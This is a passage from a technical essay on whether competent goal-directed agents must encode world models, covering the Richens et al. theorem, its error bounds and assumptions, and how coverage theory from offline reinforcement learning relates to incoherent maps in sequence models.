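The proof has the agent choose between goals. Suppose someone wants to know how often a car skids off at an icy bend. The agent can press button A, which sets the goal of skidding at most 20 times in 100 attempts, or button B, which sets the goal of skidding more than 20 times. A competent agent presses the button for the more likely outcome. Repeating the choice with different thresholds shows where the agent switches buttons, which reveals the probability of a skid.

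For $n = 101$, $\delta = 0.1$ and a true probability of 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.075. For a true probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent may have learned very little about rare events. In a deterministic world, where every probability is 0 or 1, the error is zero.

The theorem's assumptions exclude most of the capable sequence models found to have incoherent maps, so the two results do not conflict for those models. The environment must have a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, its rules must not change, and every state must be reachable from every other. A single game of Othello fails the last condition because players never remove discs. A taxi model is given a destination as its goal, but that is a single subgoal ($n = 1$), for which the theorem gives no useful limit. Richens and colleagues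 also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from an agent judged only on the state immediately after its first action.

The theorem and coverage theory are compatible. An agent that can achieve all these goals must have learned what every action does in every state, and expert recordings rarely show this. Richens and colleagues trained agents on random behaviour in an environment with 20 states and five actions. With longer recordings, the agents managed longer goals, and the recovered transition probabilities became more accurate. The recovery worked even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which the theorem assumes does not happen.

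*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and to environments they cannot fully observe, and reduces the number of goals an agent must be able to achieve. None of these results shows how the agent uses its knowledge. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

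### Where the coverage explanation comes from

Researchers who study learned dynamics models often attribute failures to poor coverage. Hansen and Wang do so for video models, and *Towards Safe World Models* draws on offline reinforcement learning. *From Word to World* (2025), which trains language models to predict how text-based environments respond to actions, concludes that expert-only recordings are not enough when the agent's behaviour changes. It also finds that the models generalise beyond the configurations they memorised. All these models predict the results of actions, so the theory of dynamics models applies to them fairly directly.

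The link is less direct for models that only continue sequences of moves. Rohatgi and colleagues apply imitation theory to next-token prediction, but they study errors in the output rather than how a network represents a map or board. Vafa, Chang and colleagues do not cite coverage theory. Neither do Balogh and Jelasity, although they test unfamiliar openings and cite one paper on offline learning, only as an example of an explicit world model. The idea that poor coverage causes incoherent maps and boards is therefore an interpretation that joins two separate lines of research.
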